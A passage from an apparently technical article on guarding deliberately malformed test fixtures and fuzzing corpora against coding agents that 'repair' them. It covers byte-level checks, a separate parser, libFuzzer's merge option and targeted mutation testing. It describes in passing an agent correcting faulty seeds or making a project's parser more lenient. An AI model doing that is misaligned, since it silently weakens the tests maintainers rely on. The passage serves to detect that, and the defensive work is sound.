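The first entry is Servo's file with the bad quote, and the test fails if an agent corrects it. The second file must end immediately after the colon. If an edit tool adds a final line break, Python still rejects the file but reports position 5, so the test also fails. The test reads the file as bytes because reading it as text could convert its line endings.

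A test that uses a separate parser works for fixtures that the project's own tests only check for crashes, and it still works if an agent makes the project's parser more lenient. But it only works for faults that the separate parser rejects. Python accepts repeated keys and lone surrogates, so fixtures for those faults need a stricter parser or a custom check. Error messages can also change between Python versions. And because the parser stops at the first error, the test can't detect damage further down the file, which a hash would catch.

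### Comparing coverage and mutation results

Maintainers can also measure how changing a fixture affects the tests. They have to run the same program code with the old and new fixtures, because a change in the code could hide the effect.

libFuzzer reports how much code a corpus covers after loading it. A lower figure after an agent's edit suggests that a seed has lost its fault. The total can stay the same, however, if the repaired seed misses one branch but reaches another. libFuzzer's merge function avoids this problem. Given two folders, it copies a file from the second into the first only if the file adds coverage:

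```
./my_fuzzer -merge=1 COPY_OF_NEW_CORPUS OLD_CORPUS
```

If libFuzzer copies any file, the old corpus has coverage that the new one lacks. The check would miss a change from `jello` to `abcde`, since both cover the same code.

Mutation testing would also reveal a loss of detection, but it is much slower because the tests must rerun for every mutant. The libraries Lima and colleagues studied averaged about 457 mutants each. At that number, a two-minute test suite would take about 15 hours for each version of the fixtures. Mutating only the branches that reject input makes the comparison practical. For the hypothetical validator's five branches, the same suite would take ten minutes per version.
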